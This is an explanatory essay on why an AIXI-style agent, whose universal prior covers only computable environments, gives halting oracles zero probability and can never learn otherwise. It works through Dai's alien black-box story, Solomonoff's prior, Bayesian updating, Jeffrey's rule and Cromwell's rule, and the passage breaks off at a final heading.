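# Why an AIXI-style agent cannot learn that hypercomputation exists

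## Hypercomputation, Bayesian updating and the alien black box

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts with a weighted mixture of every computable account of its environment, meaning every account a computer program could in principle work out. It reweights these accounts as observations arrive and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. The mixture contains no account of a world that runs on an uncomputable law, so the agent gives such a world probability zero from the start. People have argued about whether this omission is a flaw since at least July 2005, when Wei Dai presented the problem as a story in *is induction unformalizable?*, a post to an internet mailing list.

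In the story, an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some of the fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens say they can manufacture black boxes that solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given computer program will ever stop. Each box answers one query per hour. Earth gets one free sample and can buy more at a reasonable price, on condition that nobody opens a box. Scientists test the sample in every way they can and find nothing at odds with the aliens' claim, and many people are ready to buy. The artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. It declares that there is "zero probability" that such devices can exist, so the sample must have answered every query correctly by "pure chance". At one query an hour, a thousand yes-or-no questions take about six weeks. A box that guessed at random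 would get them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the AI in Dai's story still prefers that explanation to the aliens' account.

The designers of Dai's guardian gave it "UD+ASSA", a pair of ideas that another member of the list, Finney (2005), had described three days earlier in *UD + ASSA*. UD is the universal distribution, which sets the probability of any pattern of information equal to the fraction of all possible input programs that make a general-purpose computer print it. Under ASSA, the absolute self-selection assumption, observers should expect to be high-probability patterns themselves. The guardian is not called AIXI, but its trouble with the black box comes from the universal distribution, and AIXI's prior is a version of that distribution for an agent that acts.

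In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney agreed that the distribution gives halting oracles probability zero, and he concluded that nobody should base a theory of reality on it unless they are absolutely certain that oracles cannot exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, used the story to warn that people might program the idea into a real AI, which would then be "forever stuck" denying uncomputable phenomena whatever it observed. Bruno Marchal replied that he found the worry mysterious, because even a system as simple as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to show that uncomputable things exist. His reply conflates two beliefs, since an agent can know the theorem that no program computes a certain function and still give zero probability to the existence of a physical device that outputs the function's values.

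### What no Turing machine can do

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating by fixed rules. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a finite list of rules. For a given state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies what to write or which way to move, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when no rule covers its current state and symbol. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out that Python, Java and many other systems compute the same functions as these machines. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of its rules.

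No Turing machine solves the halting problem. To prove this, we number all the Turing machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and suppose that one of them, D, can always tell whether machine Tᵢ halts on input j. We can then use D to build a contrary machine that, on input i, runs for ever if Tᵢ halts on input i and halts if Tᵢ does not. The contrary machine is itself a Turing machine, so it has a number in the list, say δ. On input δ, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

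If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run for ever. Some endless loops are easy to recognise, and proofs settle some harder cases, but the theorem rules out a single procedure that gets every case right.

The halting theorem shows only that no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) stresses that Turing proved nothing that rules out some other kind of machine doing so. (The entry traces the formulation of the halting problem to Martin Davis in the early 1950s, not to Turing.) A *halting oracle* is a device that can make this determination for any program. *Hypercomputation* is any process that gives correct answers no Turing machine can compute, so a working halting oracle would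 be an example.

An accelerating Turing machine, an imaginary design, performs its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two moments. To learn whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a reserved square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two moments, the square shows the answer. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, objects that the infinite series has no last step, so describing the steps alone doesn't determine what the square shows afterward. A designer can add a rule that settles this, such as that the square changes only when the machine changes it. Müller argues that the same rule would let a machine of this kind output impossibilities such as the highest natural number.

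Two further uncomputable objects come up often in the literature on AIXI. The *Busy Beaver function*, BB(n), is the largest output of any n-state Turing machine that halts. It eventually outgrows every computable function. This is easiest to see in the variant Bédard uses, which is the longest running time among halting programs of at most n bits. A computable upper bound on that time would solve the halting problem, because any program still running after that long would never halt. A machine with some extra states can also count its own steps and print the total, so the version with outputs outgrows every computable function too.

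*Chaitin's constant*, Ω, is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply the bits of its program. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell from the bits themselves where a program ends. A program p of length |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt. Its binary digits encode the answers to the halting problem very compactly. Someone who knows the first n digits can run all programs in parallel, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts, and wait until the total reaches the number given by those digits. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running then will never halt, since its contribution would push the total above Ω. Without the digits, the same procedure still approaches Ω from below, but the person running it cannot tell how close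 the total is.

Bédard also shows that the digits of Ω are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n of them. Knowing the first few thousand digits would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can search for a counterexample and halt only if it finds one, and those digits would be enough to work out whether it halts.

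If the aliens' box is a genuine halting oracle, as they claim, its owner could also use it to compute BB(n) and the digits of Ω. To find BB(n), the owner would ask which of the finitely many n-state machines halt, run those, and take the largest output. To find digits of Ω, the owner would ask whether the running total that approaches Ω from below ever passes a given fraction.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and log loss

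Dai's guardian and AIXI both learn by Bayesian updating, which a small example can illustrate. A drawer holds five coins, four fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it three times, and it lands heads every time. Before the tosses, the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed has a *prior* probability of 1/5, and the hypothesis that it is fair has a prior of 4/5. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, which here is 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/8 for a fair one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/5 and 1/10, and dividing each of these by their sum gives the *posterior* probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3. Statisticians call this process conditioning on the evidence.

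The sum before rescaling, 3/10, is the probability that the two hypotheses together gave to three heads. A predictor's *log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and it measures the predictor's total surprise in bits. Here it is −log₂(3/10), or about 1.74 bits. A person who was certain that the coin was fair would have lost 3 bits, and would lose another with every further head. A person who was certain from the start that it was two-headed would have lost nothing. However long the run of heads, the mixture's loss can never exceed that second person's by more than log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, because the two-headed coin always contributes at least 1/5 to the probability of the run. This guarantee depends on the two-headed coin having some share of the prior.

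### How far anyone could test the box

Dai's scientists are ready to believe the aliens, but two days after the story appeared, Finney questioned how much their tests could show. If the testers gave the box problems they had already solved, success would show only that it had more computing power than humanity, perhaps not even astronomically more. They could instead give it problems they could not solve but whose answers they could check. Here Finney cited P = NP, the unproven conjecture that a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. If the conjecture were true and the aliens had found the method, an ordinary computer inside the box could pass the test. Finney thought this much easier to imagine than a true oracle. He added that a box able to solve every problem anyone gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

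Dai answered that the testers could generate hard problems with known solutions by choosing a random solution first and then constructing a random problem around it. He also noted that whether P equals NP is a purely mathematical question, and that the box could help search for a proof either way. His method allows much harder tests, but it does not resolve Finney's doubt. Some finite calculation or proof has established every answer the testers can verify, so a sufficiently powerful computer could have produced it too.

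Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also replied to the story, went further and argued that for a finite mind, "uncomputable" means in effect "uncomputable within my resources". He said the two should have equal probability because no evidence that such a mind can comprehend would distinguish them. This goes too far on the ordinary understanding of probability. Whatever is uncomputable is also uncomputable within a given mind's resources, so the two probabilities can be equal only if there is no chance that a bigger computer could do what the mind cannot. Finney's scenario allows for that chance. The limits of testing are a reason to be cautious about the aliens' claim, and perhaps to keep its probability low through a long run of successes, but they do not by themselves justify a probability of exactly zero.

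### The state of the physics

No known physical process hypercomputes. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on the claim that undecidability rules out a simulated universe, notes that nobody has shown any candidate system to be physically realisable. It gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason, but the thesis cannot support a claim about what is physically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Church and Turing were concerned with what a person can work out by rote with pencil and paper. Whether a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy is a separate question, which the entry calls open.

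Most proposals for a hypercomputer depend on something infinite. Müller's list includes infinite memory, infinitely small parts and infinitely precise measurement. The relativistic schemes are harder to dismiss, because general relativity by itself seems to allow them. In certain curved spacetimes, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can travel along a path on which it experiences infinite time, while an observer who can receive its signals waits only a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if it halts. An observer who reaches the right point without receiving a signal knows that the program never halts. Some of the scheme's advocates wrote in 2009 that it conflicts with no accepted scientific principle, including those of quantum mechanics.

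Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects block relativistic hypercomputation. They define the time advantage α as the computer's running time divided by the observer's. In flat spacetime the observer gains time by accelerating, as the travelling twin does in the twin paradox, but acceleration also exposes the observer to thermal radiation. For an observer who survives temperatures up to T and waits for a time τ, they derive ln α ≤ πTτ in natural units. The advantage can grow exponentially but stays finite, which is not enough to solve the halting problem. They find similar bounds in several curved spacetimes, including ones of the Malament–Hogarth type. The result assumes that the observer and the computer are both physical bodies. It does not cover observers who travel as pure information,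 or designs that work on other principles.

Physics gives us good reason to doubt aliens who claim to be selling an oracle, but Dai's puzzle is about what an ideal learner could come to believe. A human physicist could reasonably put the odds of a real oracle at one in a trillion and still revise them after enough correct answers. The guardian starts with a probability of zero, which would be correct if hypercomputation were self-contradictory. Müller thinks that infinitely accelerating machines are impossible in the actual world, but he sees little hope of proving that hypercomputation is impossible in every possible world.

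The story raises three questions about such a learner. The first is whether any observation or testimony could raise the probability above zero. The second is whether the zero does any harm, since an agent that denies that oracles exist might still learn to predict the box's answers well enough to benefit from them. The third is whether a better prior would avoid the problem. Dai suspected that a prior built on a more powerful kind of computer would only move the problem to a higher level. He ended his message unsure whether induction cannot be formalised, whether the right formalism is still missing, or whether human intuition on the subject is wrong.

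## How AIXI's prior is built and which worlds it omits

Dai's guardian assigns zero probability to halting oracles because of how the universal distribution works, not because anyone programmed it to reject them. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, published the distribution in 1964 to answer what a reasoner should believe before seeing any evidence. Epicurus had advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and William of Ockham is known for preferring the simplest. Solomonoff's prior partly follows both by keeping every explanation that a computer can run and giving the shorter ones more weight.

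### From coin flips to M

The construction starts with a universal Turing machine that has separate tapes for input, output and scratch work. The machine reads its input in one direction only and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol it has printed. Such a machine is *monotone*, meaning that further input can lengthen the output but cannot change what is already there. Now let a fair coin supply the input bits. Many runs print nothing, because the machine falls into an endless loop, but sometimes the flips happen to spell out a working program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the finite string x:

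M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal here if no shorter prefix of it already produces x. This condition prevents double counting. Random coin flips produce a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries, and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) drops every term of the sum except the largest, which leaves the bound M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x)). K(x) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program and so a fairly high probability. A patternless string has no program much shorter than itself, but a program can always list its bits one by one, and the length of that program is roughly the string's length plus twice the logarithm of that length. M(x) is therefore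 positive for every finite string. Any record of a thousand yes-or-no answers from the aliens' box, right or wrong, has a probability of at least about 2^(−1020), up to a constant factor that depends on the machine.

No program can compute M(x) exactly, but a running total like the one that approaches Chaitin's constant can approximate it, if it counts minimal programs whose output reaches x instead of programs that halt. M is therefore *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approach its value from below but can't tell how close it is. M is also a *semimeasure*, meaning that its probabilities may add up to less than one. Some programs print x and then loop forever and print nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x).

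### The same prior as a list of laws

M can also be written as a Bayesian mixture, like the one for the coins in the drawer but with infinitely many hypotheses. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that M is equivalent to a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. This is because a universal machine can read a self-delimiting description of another monotone machine T and then pass the remaining coin flips to a simulation of T. If the description is d bits long, the flips spell it out with probability 2^(−d), and the universal machine then prints whatever T would print on random input. If ν(x) is the probability that T's output begins with x, this description contributes 2^(−d) · ν(x) to M(x).

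Each ν that arises in this way is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, for the same reasons that M is. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν arises in this way, because we can build a machine for it. The machine treats its coin flips as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. As a program finds better lower bounds on ν, the machine reserves more of the interval for each string, keeping each string's share inside the share of the string it extends. Once the flips guarantee that the point lies in x's share, the machine prints x. The share grows to size ν(x), so x appears with probability ν(x).

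Adding up all the descriptions gives

M(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x), summed over every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν.

The weight w_ν is the sum of 2^(−d) over every description of ν, where d is the description's length in bits. The shortest description alone contributes 2^(−K(ν)). Most authors use just that term as the weight, which changes M(x) by at most a fixed factor. Switching to a different universal machine keeps the same hypotheses and changes their weights by at most a fixed factor, because either machine can simulate the other after reading a fixed number of extra bits.

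A proper law of nature should give probabilities that add up to one, but the list also contains semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less. They are included because no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. Anyone who had such a list could use it to construct a computable distribution missing from it. A program can, however, list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include every computable distribution.

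### Environments that respond to actions

M is a prior for a passive observer, but AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. In each cycle t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. An *environment* ν is a rule that assigns probabilities to the percepts given the actions, written ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t). The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, to which ν assigns no probabilities. A percept may depend on past actions but not on future ones. For a customer of the aliens, the actions would include submitting programs to the box, and the percepts would include its answers.

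AIXI's *model class*, the set of environments with positive prior weight, consists of all the lower semicomputable environments of this form. Their mixture is

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t),

where every weight is positive and the weights add up to at most one. In cycle k, an agent with a lifetime of m cycles chooses

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_(k+1)} Σ_{e_(k+1)} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

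The formula is easiest to read from the right. ξ gives the probability of a complete history, including the part that has already happened, and the bracket is the total reward still to come in that history. Each Σ averages over the percepts the environment might return in a cycle, and each max assumes the agent will then take the best available action. The two alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing again. The argmax at the front returns the first action of the best plan. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. Leike and Hutter also treat agents with no fixed lifetime, which give less weight to later rewards.

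Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the same formula with ξ spelled out as a sum over deterministic programs. Each program q that returns the percepts e₁…e_m in response to the actions a₁…a_m contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. In this form, the agent learns by elimination, since a program drops out of the sum as soon as it disagrees with the history. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

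Suppose one cycle remains and two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program outputs a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer one outputs 0 for the left lever and 3 for the right. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If the longer program output 5 for the right lever instead of 3, AIXI would pull the right. An environment with no program in the sum doesn't affect the choice, however large its reward.

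### What has no term in the sum

Every member of the model class has a program that approximates its probabilities from below, and a program is a finite string of bits. There are only countably many finite strings, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. The conceivable environments are uncountable, so the class leaves out almost all of them. No choice of weights could avoid this, because only countably many hypotheses can have nonzero weight. At most ten can have a weight of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a weight of a hundredth or more, and so on.

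A separate argument from the counting one shows that the class omits the halting oracle. Suppose some environment ν in the class behaves like the aliens' box: when the agent types in a program p, it answers "yes" with probability one if p halts and "no" with probability one if it does not. Since ν is lower semicomputable, an ordinary computer can compute rising lower bounds that converge to the probability of each answer. The bound for the correct answer must eventually exceed one half, and the bound for the wrong answer never can, because the two probabilities add up to at most one. The computer could therefore determine whether any program halts by waiting to see which bound exceeds one half. Turing's theorem rules this out, so no such ν exists.

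The proof requires only that the right answer have a probability above one half, so the class also omits a faulty oracle with a 51 per cent chance of being right about each program. The class does contain an environment that runs whatever program the agent submits, answers "yes" if it halts, and otherwise stays silent for ever. A program can approximate this environment's probabilities from below by waiting for the submitted program to halt. But no environment in the class also answers "no" whenever the submitted program runs for ever.

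The true oracle is outside the class and has no term in the sum, whereas a member with a weight as small as 2^(−1,000,000) has a term that could come to matter as evidence builds up. No computer can calculate AIXI's own choices either, but this does not enlarge the class, because the agent applies its unlimited calculation only to worlds that each have a program.

Some omissions matter less than others. The class omits a coin that lands heads with probability exactly Ω, Chaitin's constant. Including it would require a program that computes ever-tighter lower bounds on the chances of both heads and tails. Lower bounds on tails give upper bounds on Ω, and no program can converge on Ω from both sides. However, the class contains coins with computable biases arbitrarily close to Ω, and an agent that settled on one of them would get the probabilities almost exactly right. The halting oracle can't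 be approximated this closely. Any program that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many cases, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it solve the halting problem.

### Uncomputable laws and uncomputable sequences

A sequence can be uncomputable even when the law that generates it is in AIXI's class. The law of a fair coin gives every string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). A very short program computes this law, so it is in the class with a substantial weight. Yet almost every infinite sequence that a fair coin produces is uncomputable. There are only countably many computable sequences, and the coin produces each with probability zero, so their total probability is also zero. An agent watching a fair coin or a decaying atom will therefore almost certainly see a sequence that no program generates. Its prior still includes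 the right law, although the agent cannot know the individual outcomes in advance.

The sequence h has 1 as its nth digit if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. The class contains the law of a fair coin, which gives each digit of h a probability of one half, so it allows for every finite stretch of h. But it does not contain the law under which every digit of h is certain.

Let x₁…x_n be the first n digits of an infinite sequence. The prior M gives x₁…x_n a positive value for every n, and this value never increases as n grows. If the sequence is computable, some program p prints all of it and contributes 2^(−|p|) to M at every length, so M never falls below that value. Hutter uses this bound to show that M learns any computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next digit approaches one as n grows.

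Conversely, if M stays above some positive bound, the sequence must be computable. Suppose that M(x₁…x_n) stays above 1/100 for every n. The probabilities of strings of the same length add up to at most one, so fewer than a hundred strings of each length can have a probability above 1/100. A program can list these strings by computing rising lower bounds on their probabilities and adding each string when its bound passes 1/100. The strings form a tree with fewer than a hundred branches at any length, and our sequence is one of its few infinite paths.

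A program can follow that path given a finite amount of information: the greatest width that the tree reaches infinitely often, a length beyond which the tree is never wider than that, and enough opening digits to distinguish our path from the other infinite ones. Whenever the program finds that many strings of some greater length, it must have found them all. It keeps checking longer strings until all those that start with the given opening have the same next digit. This always happens because the side branches eventually end, so the program can print the sequence.

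M therefore gives every finite stretch of h a positive probability, but that probability approaches zero as the stretch grows. The prior rules out the law that produces the box's answers, even though the agent never sees a record of those answers to which the prior gave zero probability.

### The case for stopping at computable environments

Hutter and his former doctoral student Shane Legg have defended the restriction partly on practical grounds. They wanted to measure a machine's intelligence by how well it does across a wide range of environments, and a computer cannot run an uncomputable one. They add that most environments in the unrestricted class would be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn.

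The practical point applies to a test, which somebody has to run, but not to an agent's beliefs. The point about complexity is true of most uncomputable environments but does not fit the oracle, whose law can be stated in one sentence: answer "yes" if the program halts and "no" if it does not. This law has no finite Kolmogorov complexity only because K counts descriptions that a machine can carry out, and no machine can carry out this one.

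Legg and Hutter's next reason is that no law in standard physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, which concerns the probabilities of events and not the events themselves. Chaotic and quantum systems can be very hard to simulate, but a Turing machine with enough time can compute anything a quantum computer can. In his 2003 paper, Hutter discusses uncomputable physics as an objection to building AI at all. He replies that the part of the world relevant to humans seems to be mainly computable, so an AI should not need uncomputable components. This reply defends building AI on ordinary hardware, but such an AI could still entertain the hypothesis that something else in the universe is an oracle.

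Leike and Hutter acknowledge that Bayesian agents like AIXI typically do well only if the true environment is in their class, an assumption known as *realizability*. They consider it a weak assumption here because the class is so large. The class covers the known laws of physics and every simulation anyone could write. The physical evidence makes it reasonable to give environments outside the class a very small share of the prior, but AIXI gives them none.

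Legg and Hutter give two further replies in case physics turns out to be uncomputable. The first is that the discovery would probably lead to a stronger model of computation, which theorists could use to rebuild the definition of intelligence. Human scientists may well react that way, but they would have to make the revision themselves, because AIXI has no step in which it replaces its own model class. The second is that everything known so far is computable, so a computable approximation to the universe would remain extremely accurate across a huge range of situations, and an agent that could handle computable worlds would most likely still do well. This is their strongest reason because it does not depend on hypercomputation being impossible. It is a claim about the agent's performance, and its force depends on how much of the agent's reward comes from situations in which the approximation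 fails.

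## Why evidence and instruction leave a zero at zero

AIXI's mixture ξ has no term for a halting oracle, and the agent learns only by reweighting the terms in ξ. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes the Bayesian approach in three steps: choose a class of environments, give each one an initial weight, and update the weights from experience. Evidence is used only in the last step, after the first two have determined which environments can gain weight.

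### The posterior weight of a missing environment

Let x stand for all the percepts the agent has received so far, and ν(x) for the probability that environment ν returns them in response to the agent's actions. Before any data arrive, the agent's probability that ν is the true environment and also produces x is w_ν · ν(x). Adding up these products over the whole class gives ξ(x), the agent's total probability for x. Once x has happened, the agent divides each product by that total, so the posterior weight of ν is

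w_ν(x) = w_ν · ν(x) / ξ(x).

This is the same calculation that gave the two-headed coin its posterior of 2/3.

If the prior weight w_ν is zero, the posterior weight w_ν ν(x) / ξ(x) is zero whatever the value of ν(x). A hypothesis that correctly describes an oracle gives each of the oracle's answers probability one, the highest possible, but its posterior weight is still 0 · 1 / ξ(x) = 0. Each new percept e multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | x) / ξ(e | x), the probability that ν gave to e divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. This factor can be very large, but it is always finite, so a weight of zero stays zero. By the same argument, the agent's probability that no oracle exists starts at one and stays there.

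Leaving the oracle off the list of environments has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) notes that adding environments that are not lower semicomputable would not change the universal mixture, because the universal prior gives each of them zero weight. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a hypothesis with a zero prior as "refuted from the beginning", and adds that this is bad if the hypothesis is true.

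### A true oracle against a lucky coin

A much simpler agent might have only two hypotheses about the aliens' box, that it is a true oracle or that it tosses a fair coin to decide each answer. The testers submit programs whose behaviour they already know, and the box gets every one right. The oracle hypothesis gives n correct answers a probability of 1, and the coin hypothesis gives them 2^(−n), so each correct answer doubles the odds in favour of the oracle. Agents that start with a prior of one in a million or zero on the oracle respond as follows.

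| Correct answers | Odds on the oracle, prior of one in a million | Posterior, prior of one in a million | Posterior, prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10 | about 1 to 980 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20 | about 1 to 1 | 51% | 0 |
| 30 | about 1,070 to 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 40 | about 1.1 million to 1 | 99.9999% | 0 |

At one query an hour, the first agent goes from near-certain disbelief to near-certain belief in less than two days. An agent with a prior of 2^(−k) needs about k correct answers to reach even odds, so one that began at 2^(−1,000,000) would need about 114 years of hourly queries. An agent that began at zero would stay at zero after any number of correct answers.

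The example leaves out Finney's rival explanation, that the box is a very powerful computer. The box's successes would be much weaker evidence against that explanation than against luck. AIXI would also have other computable explanations better than luck. Adding these rivals changes how the rest of the probability is divided, but cannot raise the posterior of a hypothesis that began at zero.

### Why no alarm sounds

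The posterior is always well defined because AIXI's prior gives every finite record x a positive probability ξ(x). This follows from *dominance*. One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. The universal prior dominates every hypothesis in its class, including the one that makes all strings of a given length equally likely. If ξ(x) were ever zero, every posterior weight would be 0 divided by 0, and the agent would at least have a clear sign that its hypotheses had failed.

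A very small probability ξ(x) is uninformative by itself, since a fair coin gives every particular record of a thousand answers a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The size of ξ(x) also doesn't affect how the agent compares its hypotheses, because rescaling preserves the ratios between the surviving possibilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* stresses. If the history was very improbable, the rescaling factor is very large, but the existing hypotheses share all of the increase.

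Suppose the box answers questions about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order, so that a perfect record is the uncomputable sequence h. The universal prior M gives every finite record a positive probability, but its probability for the first n digits of h shrinks towards zero as n grows. M therefore gives probability zero to the claim that the box is right about every program. Even if the first n answers are correct, the probability that all the later ones will be too is the limit of M(h₁…h_(n+k)) / M(h₁…h_n) as k grows. The numerator goes to zero while the denominator stays fixed, so the limit is zero for every n.

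In Leike's thesis, the true law P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to the learner's beliefs Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This condition fails if the box is a true oracle, because the claim that all its answers are correct then has probability one under P but zero under Q.

### Uncertain evidence

Ordinary conditioning treats the evidence as certain, but a tester might only glimpse the box's display in poor light. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Let E₁, E₂, … be a list of possible observations, exactly one of which is true, and suppose that the glimpse changes their probabilities to q₁, q₂, …. The new probability of a hypothesis H is then

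P_new(H) = q₁ · P(H | E₁) + q₂ · P(H | E₂) + …

Suppose the first agent in the table, whose prior is one in a million, is 90 per cent sure after a glimpse that the box's first answer was correct. The oracle's probability is about two in a million if the answer was correct and zero if it was wrong. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average, which is about 1.8 in a million.

If the agent's prior on the oracle is zero, P(H and Eᵢ) is zero for every observation, because it can't exceed P(H). Each P(H | Eᵢ) is therefore zero, and so is their average, which Jeffrey's rule gives as the new probability of H. The rule could raise that probability only if the experience put new probability directly on "an oracle exists". Applying it would then require the agent's probabilities conditional on that statement, and the usual formula for them gives 0 divided by 0.

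Morgan argues more generally, in *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change*, that an agent which learns by conditioning can never change its mind about a proposition it has accepted, and that neither Jeffrey's rule nor infinitesimal probabilities avoid the problem. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than all of the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Giving the oracle an infinitesimal prior would avoid an exact zero, but forty correct answers would multiply that prior by only about a trillion, and the result would still be infinitesimal. No finite number of answers could raise it to one in a million.

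### Telling the agent that oracles exist

A programmer might try to teach AIXI about hypercomputation by typing "halting oracles exist" into its input. AIXI treats the sentence as a percept y like any other and multiplies each environment's weight by ν(y) / ξ(y), which favours environments in which people type such sentences. Suppose one computable environment contains a programmer who believes in oracles and types the sentence with probability 1/2, and another contains a programmer who does not believe in them but types it as a joke with probability 1/1000. The sentence multiplies the odds of the first environment relative to the second by 500. The agent could become almost certain that its programmer is sincere, but it would still give zero probability to her being right.

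The aliens' sales pitch cannot raise the probability above zero either, and neither could a complete textbook of their physics, which is only a longer string. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai makes the same point about a more powerful prior than AIXI's. If an alien claimed to own a device that even that prior rules out, the learner would assign zero probability to the claim, while a person would assign it a small positive probability.

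Hutter offers two ways to give a universal predictor background knowledge. The first is to put the knowledge y in front of the observations x and predict from the combined string. This is ordinary conditioning, so it preserves zeros. The second is to write y on an extra input tape and give each environment ν the prior weight 2^(−K(ν | y)), where K(ν | y) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν when it can read y. This changes the prior itself but still preserves zeros, because y is finite and any program that reads it could have contained it from the start. If no program computes an environment without y, none computes it with y either. A tape that listed whether each of the first million programs halts would help the agent with those programs but leave the oracle's weight at zero. To give the oracle a positive weight, the tape would need to hold the answers for every program,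 and a machine with such a tape would itself be a halting oracle.

A programmer with access to the agent's code could rewrite the prior, but this would replace the agent's starting beliefs without giving it any evidence. Whether AIXI would ever choose to make such a change itself is a separate question.

### Cromwell's rule and its limit

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, someone who gives the moon one chance in a million of being made of green cheese can change their mind when astronauts return with samples of cheese, but someone who gives it no chance will not. The exception for logic would justify giving halting oracles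 a probability of 0 only if hypercomputation were self-contradictory, which nobody has shown.

Hutter endorsed the principle that every possible hypothesis, however unlikely, needs a prior above zero in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), written with Samuel Rathmanner. His 2007 paper presents the universal prior as a remedy for zero priors in older methods, using the hypothesis that all ravens are black as an example. If a statistician treats the fraction of ravens that are black as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and spreads the prior evenly over that range, any single value, including exactly 1, has probability zero. After seeing 100 black ravens, the statistician is 99.4 per cent sure that at least 95 per cent of ravens are black, but the probability that the fraction is exactly 1 is still zero. If the statistician instead puts half the prior on exactly 1 and spreads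 the other half evenly, the same ravens raise the probability of that hypothesis to 101/102, or about 99 per cent. The universal prior likewise gives every computable fraction a probability above zero.

Hutter also claims that the universal class contains all hypotheses, even those nobody has thought of yet. This would solve an old puzzle about new theories. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein had the theory that explains it, and it is unclear what prior a Bayesian should give to a theory proposed after its evidence is known. Hutter answers that the theory was in the class all along, with a weight set by its complexity. This works for general relativity if its predictions are computable, but not for the aliens' physics, which would have a prior of zero, like the all-black hypothesis under the evenly spread prior.

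Nobody can follow Cromwell's rule completely, however. The counting argument about AIXI's class applies to any prior, so every prior must give zero to almost all of the uncountably many conceivable environments. Some of these zeros do little harm, such as the one for a coin whose bias is exactly Ω. But the counting argument doesn't require a prior to give the oracle zero. AIXI's prior does so because Solomonoff and Hutter chose a class that excludes it. A designer could move one millionth of the prior probability from the computable environments to the oracle, and the resulting agent would respond to the box's successes, though it would still give zero to other uncomputable environments.

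### Conditioning on events of probability zero

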